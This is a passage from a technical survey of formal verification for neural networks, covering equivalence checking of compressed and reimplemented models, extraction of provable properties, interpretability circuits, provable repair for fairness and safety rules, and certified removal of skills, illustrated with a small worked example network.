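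Li and Li tested two of the rules on quantized versions of all 45 aircraft networks. In about 94% of the old proofs, at least 95% of the cores still held, and reusing them made verification 14.1 times faster on average. Li and Li also removed a fifth of the connections from eight digit-recognition networks and checked local robustness. Verification was 9.2 times faster on average, but in about one proof in six, fewer than a fifth of the cores still held, and three problems took much longer to verify. Removing connections seems to invalidate more of the old reasoning than rounding weights does.

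Li and Li measured these speedups against a deliberately simple solver they wrote. A faster verifier might gain less. They suggest using an existing verifier to solve the individual cases.

### Retraining after a failed check

When a compressed network differs too much from the original, retraining can bring it closer. *Compression Repair for Feedforward Neural Networks Based on Model Equivalence Evaluation* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a product network to compute all the output differences that can occur. If the largest difference exceeds a chosen limit, the method retrains the compressed network on new sample inputs and checks again. It stops when the difference is within the limit or time runs out, so success is not guaranteed.

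Mo and colleagues set the training targets by shifting the compressed network's own outputs by a fraction of the largest difference. They avoid using the original network's outputs as targets because they expect this to cause overfitting. Every sample gets the same shift, which can be wrong for some of them. In the example, the rounded network's output is 0.1 too high at (1, 1) but exactly right at (0, 1), so lowering both targets would correct the first output but make the second wrong.

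### Two implementations of the same model

A different equivalence question for large language models is whether two programs that use the same weights compute the same mathematical function. A company may develop a model in one software library and serve it to users with another, faster one. The faster library's code arranges the calculations differently, and a mistake may produce wrong answers without any error message.

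Zhan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, check this with a tool called Emerge. It compares models in Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used library of reference implementations, with versions in vLLM, a system for running them quickly. Emerge represents each program as a computation graph, whose nodes are operations such as matrix multiplication, and works in four steps:

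1. Match the inputs and weights of the two graphs, allowing for different storage layouts.
2. If two nodes apply the same operation to equal inputs, mark their outputs as equal.
3. Run both programs to find other nodes with nearly equal values, and propose a general rewrite rule that would explain each match.
4. Check the rule, mark the nodes as equal if it passes, and continue until the final outputs match or the tool reaches a fixed limit on the number of rounds.

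For example, one GPT-2 implementation stores a weight matrix c and computes a·c + b. The other stores the transpose of c and transposes it back during the calculation. The two expressions are equal for every a, b and c, so Emerge can reuse this rule in every layer.

The approach scales because the rewrite rules hold whatever the weights are, so the verifier doesn't have to work out which neurons are active or bound any values. It can treat a ReLU or a softmax as a black box that gives equal outputs for equal inputs. The amount of work depends on the number of operations in the graph, while verifiers that analyze weights may have to check every combination of neuron signs. But rewriting can't relate networks with different weights, because no rule turns a weight of −1 into −0.9. It therefore can't compare a network with its pruned, quantized or retrained version.

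Emerge matched the outputs for all five model families tested, taking 11 seconds for a small GPT-2 model and 350 seconds for a Mistral model with 12 billion parameters. Each model needed only 14 to 21 rules. The time can still grow quickly with depth, because the number of node pairs to compare can grow with the square of the number of nodes. Zhan and colleagues have not tested models with 200 billion parameters.

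Emerge also detected 10 of 13 known bugs and found eight new problems, which developers confirmed. In one case, vLLM lacked a scaling step that a Qwen model needs for long texts. Two of the three missed bugs were in code branches that the test inputs never reached.

A match gives a weaker guarantee than the proofs described earlier in this section. An SMT solver proved 64 of the 86 rules used across the five models. Random testing supported the other 22, including rules for attention, where vLLM combines many operations into one opaque routine. Zhan and colleagues saw no tested rule cause a false match, but they acknowledge that one could. The tool also ignores small rounding differences, so two programs that match may still produce slightly different numbers.

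Earlier tools, including Entangle and Scalify, use rewriting to check that dividing a model among several processors doesn't change its function, but they rely on rules written by hand. *EquivFusion* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead compares programs with circuits bit by bit. It gives both the same inputs and uses a solver to check whether any output bit can differ. It proved that a circuit for multiplying and adding two pairs of 8-bit numbers matched its PyTorch program when the output had 8 bits. With 32-bit outputs, it found a mismatch in how the circuit handled the signs of intermediate values. The method accounts for the hardware's exact arithmetic, but the published examples are no larger than this circuit and one that sorts eight numbers.

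## Extracting provable properties from a trained network

In the earlier sections, someone chose a condition on the inputs and a verifier checked what the network does there. This section covers the reverse problem, finding which inputs provably produce a given output. The result is still a rule of the form "if A, then the output satisfies B", but a program computes A from the trained network. A can describe the inputs or the hidden neurons.

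For the example network, let B be an output of at least 1.5. Since f(x1, x2) = max(x1 + x2, 2·x1), the inputs that produce it have x1 ≥ 0.75 or x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5. These inputs fill 28.1% of the unit square. A program has to find this region using only the weights.

### Activation patterns

An activation pattern lists which neurons are on (have a positive output) and which are off. The network is linear over all inputs that share a full pattern, so a single input is enough to derive a proven rule. At (0.9, 0.2), both neurons are on and the network computes 2·x1. This proves the rule "if x1 > x2 and x1 ≥ 0.75, the output is at least 1.5", which covers 21.9% of the square. At (0.6, 0.95), the second neuron is off, and the condition for the same output bound is x1 ≤ x2 and x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5. This second rule covers the rest of the inputs with an output of at least 1.5, which make up 6.2% of the square.

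In a larger network, a full pattern may fit only one input and a few near copies of it. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) therefore describes ways to find shorter patterns. One method starts with the full pattern of one input and drops the conditions on whole layers, beginning with the last. After each step, Reluplex checks whether the remaining pattern still guarantees the output. When the method reaches a layer it can't drop, it tries dropping that layer's conditions one neuron at a time and keeps only those needed for the proof.

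On a digit classifier with ten layers of ten neurons, each resulting pattern covered between 1 and 3,904 of the 60,000 training images. One pattern for the digit 9 had to fix all 100 neurons and covered a single image.

The other method learns candidates from data:

1. Run the network on many inputs and record the output and which neurons in one hidden layer are on.
2. Train a decision tree to predict the output from these on/off values. Each path through the tree is a candidate pattern.
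3. Discard candidates that have exceptions in the data, and rank the rest by how many inputs they cover.
4. Ask a verifier to prove the best candidates. If it finds a counterexample, add conditions on more neurons and try again, at most twice.

A pattern in a hidden layer can cover many separate input regions, so it can group inputs that look different but that the network treats alike.

### How many candidates were proved

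On one ACAS Xu network, the decision trees took 4.5 minutes and produced about 45,000 candidates. Gopinath and colleagues describe a proof based on one of them, a pattern for "clear of conflict" that covered 109,417 of about 384,000 recorded inputs. That candidate failed verification, but they proved a tightened version, which fixes 48 of the layer's 50 neurons, in five minutes. They don't report how many inputs the tightened version covers. They also derived 3,600 narrower patterns from the same inputs and proved all of them, in about a minute each.

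The proven pattern also helped verify rules written by people. To prove that every input in a region gets "clear of conflict", a verifier can show that the region always produces the pattern and that the pattern always produces the advice. This took 7 minutes for one rule, compared with 31 minutes for a direct proof. For another rule, the direct proof had timed out after 12 hours. No single pattern covered that rule's region, so the region was divided into parts that were checked in parallel, and the longest check took 2 hours and 10 minutes.

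*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that automates these steps, using Marabou as the verifier. Its patterns can also include thresholds on neuron values. In the example network, no on/off pattern alone guarantees an output of at least 1.5, but requiring the first neuron's value to be at least 1.5 does, because the second neuron never subtracts from the output.

The table shows four of the tool's rules, none of which had an exception in the training data. Precision is the share of matching test images for which the rule was right. CLIP is a large model that matches images with text, and its task here was to tell cars from trucks.

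| Rule predicts | Training images covered | Precision on test images | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 5 | 4,332 | 100% | proved in 15 seconds |
| Digit 2 | 917 | 94.7% | rules out the labels 4 to 9; timed out for 0, 1 and 3 |
| CLIP is correct | 277 | 67.0% | none |
| CLIP is wrong | 21 | 36.4% | none |

The proof for the digit 5 is weaker than it looks because it covers only pixel and neuron values within the ranges seen in the matching training images. The rule also uses a final layer of ten neurons, which appear to be the ten digit scores, so it mostly restates that the score for 5 is high and the others are lower.

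The only support for the CLIP rules is statistical, and it is weak. The reported percentages imply that CLIP classified 100 test images correctly and 49 incorrectly, which is 67% correct. The rule for correct answers did no better than that.

### Covering all the inputs that give an output

The preimage of an output condition is the set of all inputs whose outputs satisfy it. Methods based on activation patterns find parts of this set one region at a time, without measuring how much they miss, while preimage approximation tries to capture the whole set. Computing the preimage exactly takes time exponential in the number of neurons, so *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) approximates it from the inside with polytopes, which are regions with flat sides. Every input in these polytopes provably gives the desired output. *PREMAP* (Zhang,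 Wang and colleagues, 2024) extends the method and adds a full treatment of outer approximations, which contain every input that gives the desired output but may contain others too.

Both covers come from the linear bounds that ordinary verifiers compute. In the example, the second neuron is at least α·(x1 − x2) for any α between 0 and 1, so

f(x1, x2) ≥ (1 + α)·x1 + (1 − α)·x2.

Wherever the right-hand side is at least 1.5, the output is too. With α = 0, this gives the triangle x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5, which fills 12.5% of the square. With α = 1, it gives x1 ≥ 0.75, which fills 25%. PREMAP chooses α to enlarge the polytope, whereas an ordinary verifier would choose it to raise the lowest value of the bound. PREMAP estimates the polytope's volume by counting how many random points fall inside. The upper bound from the first section, 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5, gives an outer polytope that fills 50% of the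 square.

The polytope x1 ≥ 0.75 covers 89% of the preimage. If the target is 90%, PREMAP has to continue:

1. Choose the part of the input region where the estimated gap between the cover and the preimage is largest.
2. Split it by halving the range of one input or by fixing the sign of one neuron.
3. Compute a new polytope for each half, again adjusting the slopes to improve the volume.
4. Stop when the cover reaches the target or the number of rounds reaches its limit.

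In the example, halving the range of either input does not increase the coverage. Splitting on the second neuron's sign makes the bound exact in both halves, and the two polytopes together cover the full 28.1%.

PREMAP chooses which input's range to halve by trying each one and comparing the resulting volumes. Early inner covers are often empty, so volume alone would not distinguish the choices. PREMAP therefore also gives partial credit to points that nearly satisfy the bounds, which halved the running time on average for inner covers of the control networks. When choosing a neuron, it picks the one whose sign divides the random points most evenly.

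As in ordinary verification, splitting inputs works better than splitting neurons when the network has few inputs, because halving one input's range can make many neurons stable. On one pole-balancing problem, input splitting needed 3 polytopes, compared with 106 for neuron splitting.

The table shows results for inner covers. The target was 90% for the first two networks and 75% for the others. The control networks were tested on part of their input space, and the digit problems concern changes to a single image.

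| Network | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Polytopes | Preimage covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a parking space | 2 | 20 | 4 | 94.5% | 1.1 s |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 4 | 21 | 15 | 90.8% | 11 s |
| Balancing a pole | 4 | 128 | 66 | 75.5% | 31 s |
| Landing on the moon | 8 | 128 | 97 | 75.1% | 76 s |
| Flying in formation | 8 | 512 | 677 | 75.0% | 590 s |
| Digits, each pixel changed by up to 0.09 | 784 | 600 | 563 | 75.1% | 366 s |
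| Digits, any 4 × 4 patch in the centre | 784 | 600 | 678 | 42.7% | 514 s |

An exact method took 53 minutes for the parking network and 106 minutes for collision avoidance. Outer covers often need fewer polytopes. For formation flying, 43 polytopes were enough for a cover 24% larger than the preimage.

An inner cover can prove that a rule holds for at least a certain share of a region, even if the rule fails somewhere. Zhang and colleagues considered encounters in which the aircraft is above an intruder and climbing while the intruder descends, so the right advice is "clear of conflict". PREMAP found polytopes that cover 90.8% of these encounters in under six seconds. In the remaining 9.2%, the network may give wrong advice, or the cover may be incomplete. An outer cover may include inputs with other outputs, so it can prove only a maximum share.

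The coverage percentages in the table are estimated from random points, although each polytope is proven. On a digit problem with pixel changes of up to 0.04, α,β-CROWN gave no answer after 267 seconds, while PREMAP took three seconds to find two polytopes with an estimated coverage of 100%. That estimate doesn't prove local robustness, because the samples could have missed a small gap containing a misclassified image.

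*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to convolutional networks and makes it at least ten times faster on control tasks. For patches on images, the new version finishes about three times as many non-trivial problems within the time limit. It also computes confidence intervals for the volumes and can weight inputs by how common they are, which allows outcomes to be compared between groups of people.

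### Circuits that provably match the whole network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour through its internal parts. They look for a circuit, a subset of neurons or filters that reproduces the behaviour when fixed values replace the rest, and usually test it on sample inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead use α,β-CROWN to prove that the circuit and the full network agree to within a chosen tolerance throughout a region of inputs.

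In the example, a circuit that keeps the first neuron and replaces the second with 0 computes x1 + x2. At (0.3, 0.3) it matches the full network exactly, so it would pass a test on that input. But if each coordinate can change by 0.1, the second neuron can reach 0.2, and the circuit fails at a tolerance of 0.1. Around (0.3, 0.7), the second neuron stays at 0 under changes of the same size, so the circuit remains exact.

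The proof uses a product network in which the full network and the circuit share their input. The search begins with all components and works from the last layer to the first, removing each component if the verifier can still prove agreement without it.

| Network | Components | Mean size, tested on samples | Sampled circuits that agree throughout the region | Mean size, proven | Time per proven circuit |
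|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | over 30 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| Runway images | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

The sampling method took less than a second, but most of its circuits failed somewhere in the region. The proven circuits needed only about one to three more components on average.

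However, each circuit covers only small neighbourhoods of three images, and for digits each pixel can change by at most 0.01. When Hadad and colleagues raised this limit to 0.05, the average circuit grew to 28.8 neurons, almost the whole network, so it explained very little. For the classifiers, the main tests also compare only the correct class's score, so a proven circuit could still predict a different class.

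Setting removed neurons to zero may give them values they never take in practice. Hadad and colleagues therefore also prove that the circuit's output at the chosen images stays close to the network's when the removed parts take any combination of values that an input in the region can produce.

Removing components one by one doesn't always give the smallest circuit. If two components cancel each other out, removing either one breaks the agreement, but removing both doesn't. Hadad and colleagues prove conditions under which adding components never breaks the agreement. Their search then leaves no group of components that could still be removed, although a different, smaller circuit may exist. To check for one, they look for small groups of components from which every valid circuit needs at least one member. These groups give a minimum size for any valid circuit. Some of the circuits they found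 for digits reached this minimum, so no smaller ones exist.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that the circuit stays stable when the data used to find it change. It also warns that people may mistake a certified explanation for a complete account of the network's behaviour.

### When an extracted property describes a fault

A proof of an extracted property shows how the network behaves, but that behavior may be wrong. In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues took an image of a 1 that their network misclassified as a 2, and computed a box of similar images that all get the label 2. Developers can draw more images from the box to study the mistake and retrain the network.

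The same limit applies to properties that look desirable. Prophecy learned its rule for the digit 5 from correctly classified images, but the verifier proved only that the network classifies any image satisfying the rule as a 5, not that every such image shows a 5.

Recognising a fault requires a standard from outside the network. Suppose that only applicants in the example with x1 ≥ 0.75 should be approved, whatever their x2. The extracted region wrongly includes the triangle where x1 < 0.75 and x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5, which fills 3.1% of the square. A verifier that checked the intended rule could return a single counterexample, such as (0.6, 0.95), whereas the extracted region shows every wrongly approved applicant and that a high x2 is the reason.

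Experts can supply such a standard if they can read the property. One property extracted from an ACAS Xu network covers an intruder 48,608 feet away, directly behind the aircraft and flying in nearly the opposite direction. In that case the network advises "clear of conflict" whatever the two speeds, and experts confirmed that this was valid and new to them. But many of the extracted regions are very thin. All 20 boxes listed in the paper's appendix fix the intruder's heading to one value or to a range of 0.01 radians. Reviewing 677 polytopes with eight inputs, or even one polytope with 784 pixels, would be much harder.

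A monitor can use extracted properties without anyone having to judge each one. Prophecy learns separate patterns for correct and wrong answers and uses them to label each new answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain. Other tools use its patterns to detect inputs that an attacker has tampered with or to guide repairs. A monitor can also use unproven patterns, but it then needs testing on fresh data, as the CLIP rules show.

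## Repairing a network so that a property provably holds

When a verifier finds a counterexample, the developer still has to correct the network. Provable repair changes the weights so that a stated property is certain to hold, and usually keeps the change as small as possible.

A repair can make the property hold on a list of inputs, a set of polytopes or the whole input region. For a list, anyone can check the result by running the repaired network on every input. Polytopes and the whole region contain infinitely many inputs, so checking the result there requires a proof.

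The usual alternative is fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on the inputs that the network gets wrong. It may fix the outputs for all of them, but it guarantees nothing about the inputs between them. If it fails, the developer can't tell whether other training settings would have worked or no repair exists.

Any repair can also change the network's behaviour on other inputs. Researchers measure drawdown, the accuracy lost on inputs unrelated to the fault, and generalization, the accuracy gained on similar inputs that the repair did not include.

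### Choosing between repairs

Write the example network as a·ReLU(x1 + x2) + c·ReLU(x1 − x2), where the output weights a and c are both 1 at first. Let x2 again be a protected attribute that is 0 or 1, with approval at an output of at least 1.5. Applicants then need

x1 ≥ 1.5/(a + c) if x2 = 0, and x1 ≥ 1.5/a − 1 if x2 = 1.

To make the network individually fair, a repair has to equalize these thresholds, which are now 0.75 and 0.5. The table shows three ways to do this and their effects if x1 is uniform on [0, 1].

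| Repair | a | c | Both thresholds | Sum of changes | Largest change | Effect on approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise c | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 25% of the x2 = 0 group gain approval |
| Lower a | 0.823 | 1 | 0.823 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 32% of the x2 = 1 group and 7% of the x2 = 0 group lose it |
| Change both | 0.857 | 1.143 | 0.75 | 0.286 | 0.143 | 25% of the x2 = 1 group lose it |

Lowering a is the smallest repair if size means the sum of the weight changes, but changing both weights is the smallest if size means the largest single change. Neither measure depends on who gets approved, so a lender that wants the lower threshold has to include it in the property.

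Stating the threshold also makes the problem easier. For a threshold of 0.5, the conditions 0.5·(a + c) = 1.5 and 1.5·a = 1.5 are linear in the weights. If any common threshold is allowed, the condition is a² = c·(1.5 − a), which is nonlinear.

### Why repair is harder than verification

The weights are known numbers during verification but unknowns during repair, and unknown weights in different layers multiply each other. If w is the second neuron's weight on x1 and c is its output weight, the neuron contributes c·w·x1 to the output when x2 = 0 and the neuron is on. A linear program can't contain the product c·w when both weights are unknown, even if x1 is known.

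Changing only one layer avoids these products, but a hidden weight also determines where its neuron switches on. In the compression example, rounding one weight moved this boundary from x1 = x2 to x1 = 0.9·x2, so the network computed a different linear expression for inputs between the two lines. Sotoudeh and Thakur point out in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) that repairing even one layer is NP-hard. They report that an earlier exact method by Goldberger and colleagues could repair an aircraft network on only three inputs after running for a few days.

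Repairing a network over a whole region requires deciding whether there are weights for which every input in the region satisfies the property. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) places this problem in the class ∃∀ℝ, which contains problems of deciding whether some real numbers satisfy a polynomial condition for all values of other real numbers. If each changed weight can take only finitely many values, the problem is in Σ₂ᵖ, one level above the class that contains ordinary verification. Wurm only conjectures that repair is among the hardest problems in these classes, so it could be easier.

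A related result by Wurm shows that unknown weights make verification harder. The standard verification problems can be solved in polynomial time when every neuron outputs its weighted sum without applying a ReLU. Verification of these networks becomes NP-hard if the weights can also vary, even within very narrow ranges.

### Decoupling activations from values

Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid the moving boundaries by giving the network two copies of its weights. The activation copy determines which neurons are on, and the value copy computes the output using that pattern. At first the copies are identical, so the network behaves as before. The repair then changes one layer of the value copy.

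For a given input x, the on/off pattern no longer depends on the weights being changed. The new output is therefore exactly

N(x) + J·Δ,

where N(x) is the old output, Δ lists the weight changes and J is the derivative of the output with respect to those weights. Each requirement on the output becomes a linear inequality in Δ. A linear program finds the smallest Δ that satisfies them all, or proves that no repair of that layer exists in the decoupled network.

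The same idea works for polytopes. The boundaries between linear pieces stay where they are, so the output on each piece still takes its extreme values at the corners. Suppose the example network's output must never exceed 1.8 on the unit square. The diagonal x1 = x2 cuts the square into two triangles, whose corners are the four corners of the square. At (0, 0) the output is always 0. The other three corners give

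a + c ≤ 1.8 at (1, 0), 2·a ≤ 1.8 at (1, 1), and a ≤ 1.8 at (0, 1).

Setting a = c = 0.9 satisfies all three, which proves the limit for the whole square.

The linear program takes time polynomial in the number of corners, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially. For networks the size of ACAS Xu, existing methods could list the pieces only along lines and two-dimensional planes.

A decoupled network's output can also jump. Suppose the repair changes the second neuron's weight from −1 to −0.9 in the value copy only. The neuron still switches on at x1 = x2, but its value there is now 0.1·x2 instead of 0, so the output jumps from 1 to 1.05 as the input crosses the diagonal at (0.5, 0.5). Repairing a linear output layer avoids such jumps because no ReLU follows it, and the result is still an ordinary network.

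### Side effects and generalization

Sotoudeh and Thakur compared their method with fine-tuning on three tasks. The first was to correct SqueezeNet, an 18-layer image classifier, on 752 photographs, most of which it got wrong. The second was to ensure the right label for every image on 100 lines, each running from a clear image of a digit to a foggy version. The third was to make a network satisfy φ8, the ACAS Xu rule whose violation was a real defect, on ten two-dimensional planes. Drawdown and generalization are in percentage points.

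| Task | Method | Drawdown | Generalization | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Provable repair, best layer | 5.3 | – | 8 min |
| Photographs | Fine-tuning, two settings | 15.4 and 13.4 | – | 82 and 153 min |
| Digits | Provable repair, layer 2 | 2.4 | 42.9 | 11 min |
| Digits | Provable repair, layer 3 | 5.9 | 46.0 | 18 s |
| Digits | Fine-tuning, two settings | 31.4 and 3.2 | 37.7 and 60.0 | 3 s and 2 s |
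| ACAS Xu | Provable repair, last layer | 0 | 94.7 | 21 s |
| ACAS Xu | Fine-tuning | 11.9 | about 96 | stopped after 78 min |

Fine-tuning also corrected all 752 photographs, but provable repair had smaller side effects and ran faster. It also proved that two of the ten layers could not be repaired. However, the table shows results only for the layer with the least drawdown, and repairing earlier layers could cause much more.

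On the digits, the better fine-tuning setting generalized more than provable repair, had similar drawdown, and took less time. But fine-tuning gave no guarantees about whole lines, and its results depended heavily on the settings. With 50 lines, one setting never finished and left the network's accuracy near chance.

The aircraft repair guaranteed φ8 only on the ten planes. Sotoudeh and Thakur also tested 5,466 counterexamples from other planes, and 290 of them still violated φ8 after the repair. The repaired network therefore still violates φ8 somewhere in the property's full five-dimensional region.

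*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 methods for correcting wrong predictions, most of which give no proof. No method fixed the most errors while also improving accuracy and preserving fairness, robustness and the original model's correct answers. The study cites interviews in which practitioners gave such side effects as a reason for not using these methods. The methods also worked less well on larger models.

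### Keeping the original architecture

*Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) presents APRNN, a tool that repairs a network without adding a second copy of its weights. APRNN chooses the neurons' on/off pattern in advance and adds inequalities that force every neuron to follow it. Repair is then a linear program that can change the weights of one layer and the biases of that layer and all later ones. Repeating the process allows changes to the weights of several layers.

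APRNN requires all corners of a polytope to have the same activation pattern, so the repaired network is linear over the entire polytope. Tao and colleagues show why with a small network whose output must stay between 0 and 0.4 for inputs from 1.5 to 3. Repairing only the two endpoints gave outputs of 0.35 and 0.4 there, but 0.53 at 2, where the function bends. APRNN first moves the bend to 3 and then repairs the endpoints.

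Making the network linear on a large polytope can remove useful behaviour. In the example, adding 1 to the second neuron's input keeps that neuron on throughout the unit square, and subtracting 1 from the output leaves the output below the diagonal unchanged. The network then computes 2·x1 everywhere on the square, so its output at (0, 1) falls from 1 to 0. Fixing the activation pattern can also leave no solution, even when a repair with another pattern exists.

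APRNN's running time is polynomial in the number of corners, but a box with n inputs has 2ⁿ corners. An aircraft network with five inputs gives 32 corners, and an image with 784 pixels gives about 10²³⁶. APRNN can still repair large image networks if the repair covers only single images or polytopes with few corners. Tao and colleagues used it to repair the image classifiers VGG19 and ResNet152, and report that it was faster and generalized better than repair with decoupled networks or REASSURE.

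REASSURE, a tool by Fu and Li, repairs a network without changing its existing weights. For each linear piece that contains a faulty input, it adds a small patch network that corrects the output on that piece. According to *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021), this works for pieces with 784 dimensions, while the decoupled method doesn't scale beyond two dimensions.

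For transformers, the guarantees cover listed inputs. The method in *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur) guarantees the right label for every image in a chosen set without changing the architecture. *WARP* (2026) repairs language classifiers by changing one layer before the final one. It approximates the effect of the weight changes as linear and looks for an update that corrects the wrong answers while preserving other correct ones. Running the repaired model on the listed inputs shows whether the approximation was accurate enough.

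### Fairness for chosen people

ProF, a tool described by Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, repairs individual fairness around 100 people from the training data. Each person's neighbourhood contains everyone who differs only in the protected attributes, and in some tests also slightly in one other input. The repair has two steps:

1. Compute interval bounds on the values that enter the last layer, and use gradient descent to narrow them. A second training term, measured on up to 500 examples, helps to preserve accuracy.
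2. Solve a MILP for the smallest change to the last layer that gives everyone in each neighbourhood the same decision.

The first step makes the network fairer, but only the second provides a proof. That step needs one binary variable per person, to choose between "yes" and "no" for the whole neighbourhood, so the number of these variables doesn't grow with the network.

In the second step, the unknown weights of the last layer multiply hidden values that are also unknown. ProF removes these products with linear programming duality. The MILP solves for multipliers that combine the linear bounds on the hidden values into a lower bound on the output, instead of solving for the hidden values that give the lowest output. The new weights and the multipliers then appear only in linear expressions. The upper bound works the same way.

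ProF uses linear bounds here because intervals would force larger changes. In the example, the network approves an applicant with x1 = 0.6 only if x2 = 1. As x2 ranges from 0 to 1, the first neuron lies in [0.6, 1.6] and the second in [0, 0.6]. With these intervals, the output can reach 1.6·a + 0.6·c, so ProF would have to lower a to below 0.56 to guarantee refusal for every x2. The linear upper bound on the second neuron is 0.6·(1 − x2), which falls as the first neuron's value rises, so lowering a to just under 0.94 is enough.

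This repair guarantees equal treatment only for applicants with x1 = 0.6. The thresholds for the two groups become about 0.77 and 0.60, so the decision still depends on x2 for about 17% of applicants, down from 25%.

Ma and colleagues tested nine combinations of data set and protected attribute. Before the repair, an average of 9.2% of the 100 chosen people could get a different decision within their neighbourhood. After it, provably none could. Most of the proofs therefore concern people whom the original network already treated consistently.

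The improvement for everyone else is measured, not proven:

| Inputs tested | Unfair cases before | Unfair cases after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full data sets | 10.56% | 0.43% | 95.9% |
| 100,000 random points in the input space | 4.79% | 0.33% | 93.2% |

The best competing method achieved reductions of 71% and 73%. Ma and colleagues also used four tools that search for unfair cases, and on average these found 84% to 95% fewer after the repair. But on the income network repaired for race, one tool still found 74% as many unfair cases as before.

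ProF took 18 seconds on average and reduced accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. On the German credit data, the tests found no remaining unfair cases, but accuracy fell from 72.7% to 69.7%, about what a model would get by always predicting the more common answer.

### Enforcing a rule for every pair of inputs

*SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) enforces relational rules over the whole input region. Each rule restricts the difference between two outputs whenever the difference between their inputs lies within given limits. The rules include global robustness, monotonicity and a form of individual fairness that limits the change in a score.

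SMiLE adds two simple functions to the main network. These compute a lower and an upper limit for each value that enters the final linear layer, and the network clips the values to those limits. A verifier can then treat every value between the limits as possible, without analyzing the main network, however large it is.

Suppose the output in the example must stay between 2·x1 − 0.05 and 2·x1 + 0.05. If two inputs differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate, the limits prove that their outputs differ by at most 0.3, whatever the main network computes. However, clipping also reduces the output at (0, 1) from 1 to 0.05. Training therefore has to find limits that satisfy the rule and still allow accurate predictions:

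1. Train the main network and both limits for accuracy, with a penalty if the lower limit exceeds the upper one.
2. Search for a pair of inputs that breaks the rule, and continue training with a penalty for the violation. Increase the penalty while the violation persists.
3. After training, keep searching for counterexamples and adjust the weights to remove each one.

If the search proves that no counterexample remains, the rule holds for every pair of inputs. If the process reaches its step limit first, it returns an upper bound on the remaining violation.

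Ignoring the main network can make the proof stricter than the rule requires. The search treats the clipped values of the two runs as independent, so even the outputs for two identical inputs could appear to differ by the full gap between the limits, which is 0.1 in the example. Because monotonicity allows no decrease, proving exact monotonicity would require limits that leave no gap in the output, and the main network could then no longer affect the output.

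Francobaldi and colleagues tested monotonicity on synthetic data, robustness on handwritten digits and fairness on three data sets about people. They report that the method consistently achieved its guarantees, and that its accuracy and running times were competitive with those of methods designed for a single property.

### Proving that an edit removes a skill

Some edits are meant to remove an ability, such as producing harmful answers, without damaging other abilities. Developers may switch off neurons, set weights to zero or add a constant to hidden values, and usually test the result on examples. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) instead proves that an edit removes one ability and preserves another for every input in chosen regions.

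In the example, suppose the unwanted skill is approving applicants with x1 ≥ 0.75 and x2 ≤ 0.4. The network approves all of them, since its output is at least 2·x1. Setting c to 0 leaves x1 + x2, which is at most 1.4 in this region, so the edited network rejects all of them. Where x2 ≥ x1, the second neuron was already off, so the edit provably changes nothing. Uddin and colleagues also compute how far the region can grow before the proof fails. Here, the upper limit on x2 can rise by any amount less than 0.1.

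They prove that no fixed testing procedure with finitely many queries can guarantee removal if it sees only the network's outputs, even if it chooses each query using earlier answers. The reason is that three ReLUs can form a peak of any width:

β·(ReLU(x − p + w) − 2·ReLU(x − p) + ReLU(x − p − w)).

This expression equals β·w at x = p and 0 wherever x is at least w away from p. If no test input lies within w of p, adding the expression to the network changes no test result, but the network can still have the skill near p. In one constructed network, the skill appeared to be gone at all 40,401 grid points and 300 random inputs tested, but an SMT solver found an input where it remained, in a band 0.0006 wide. Uddin and colleagues also found such gaps in ordinarily trained models with four or five inputs, although the gaps filled less than 0.00015% of the input space. The theorem does not cover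 randomized tests or methods that inspect the weights.

The SMT solver works on small piecewise-linear models, including a simplified transformer. For a small transformer with standard softmax and layer normalisation, Uddin and colleagues used bound propagation, which handled about nine times as many varying input dimensions as the exact solver. These proofs cover regions of embeddings rather than sets of texts.

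Proving that a skill has been removed also requires an exact test for whether an output shows that skill. An approval threshold provides one, but Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that real harmful abilities may have no exact definition.
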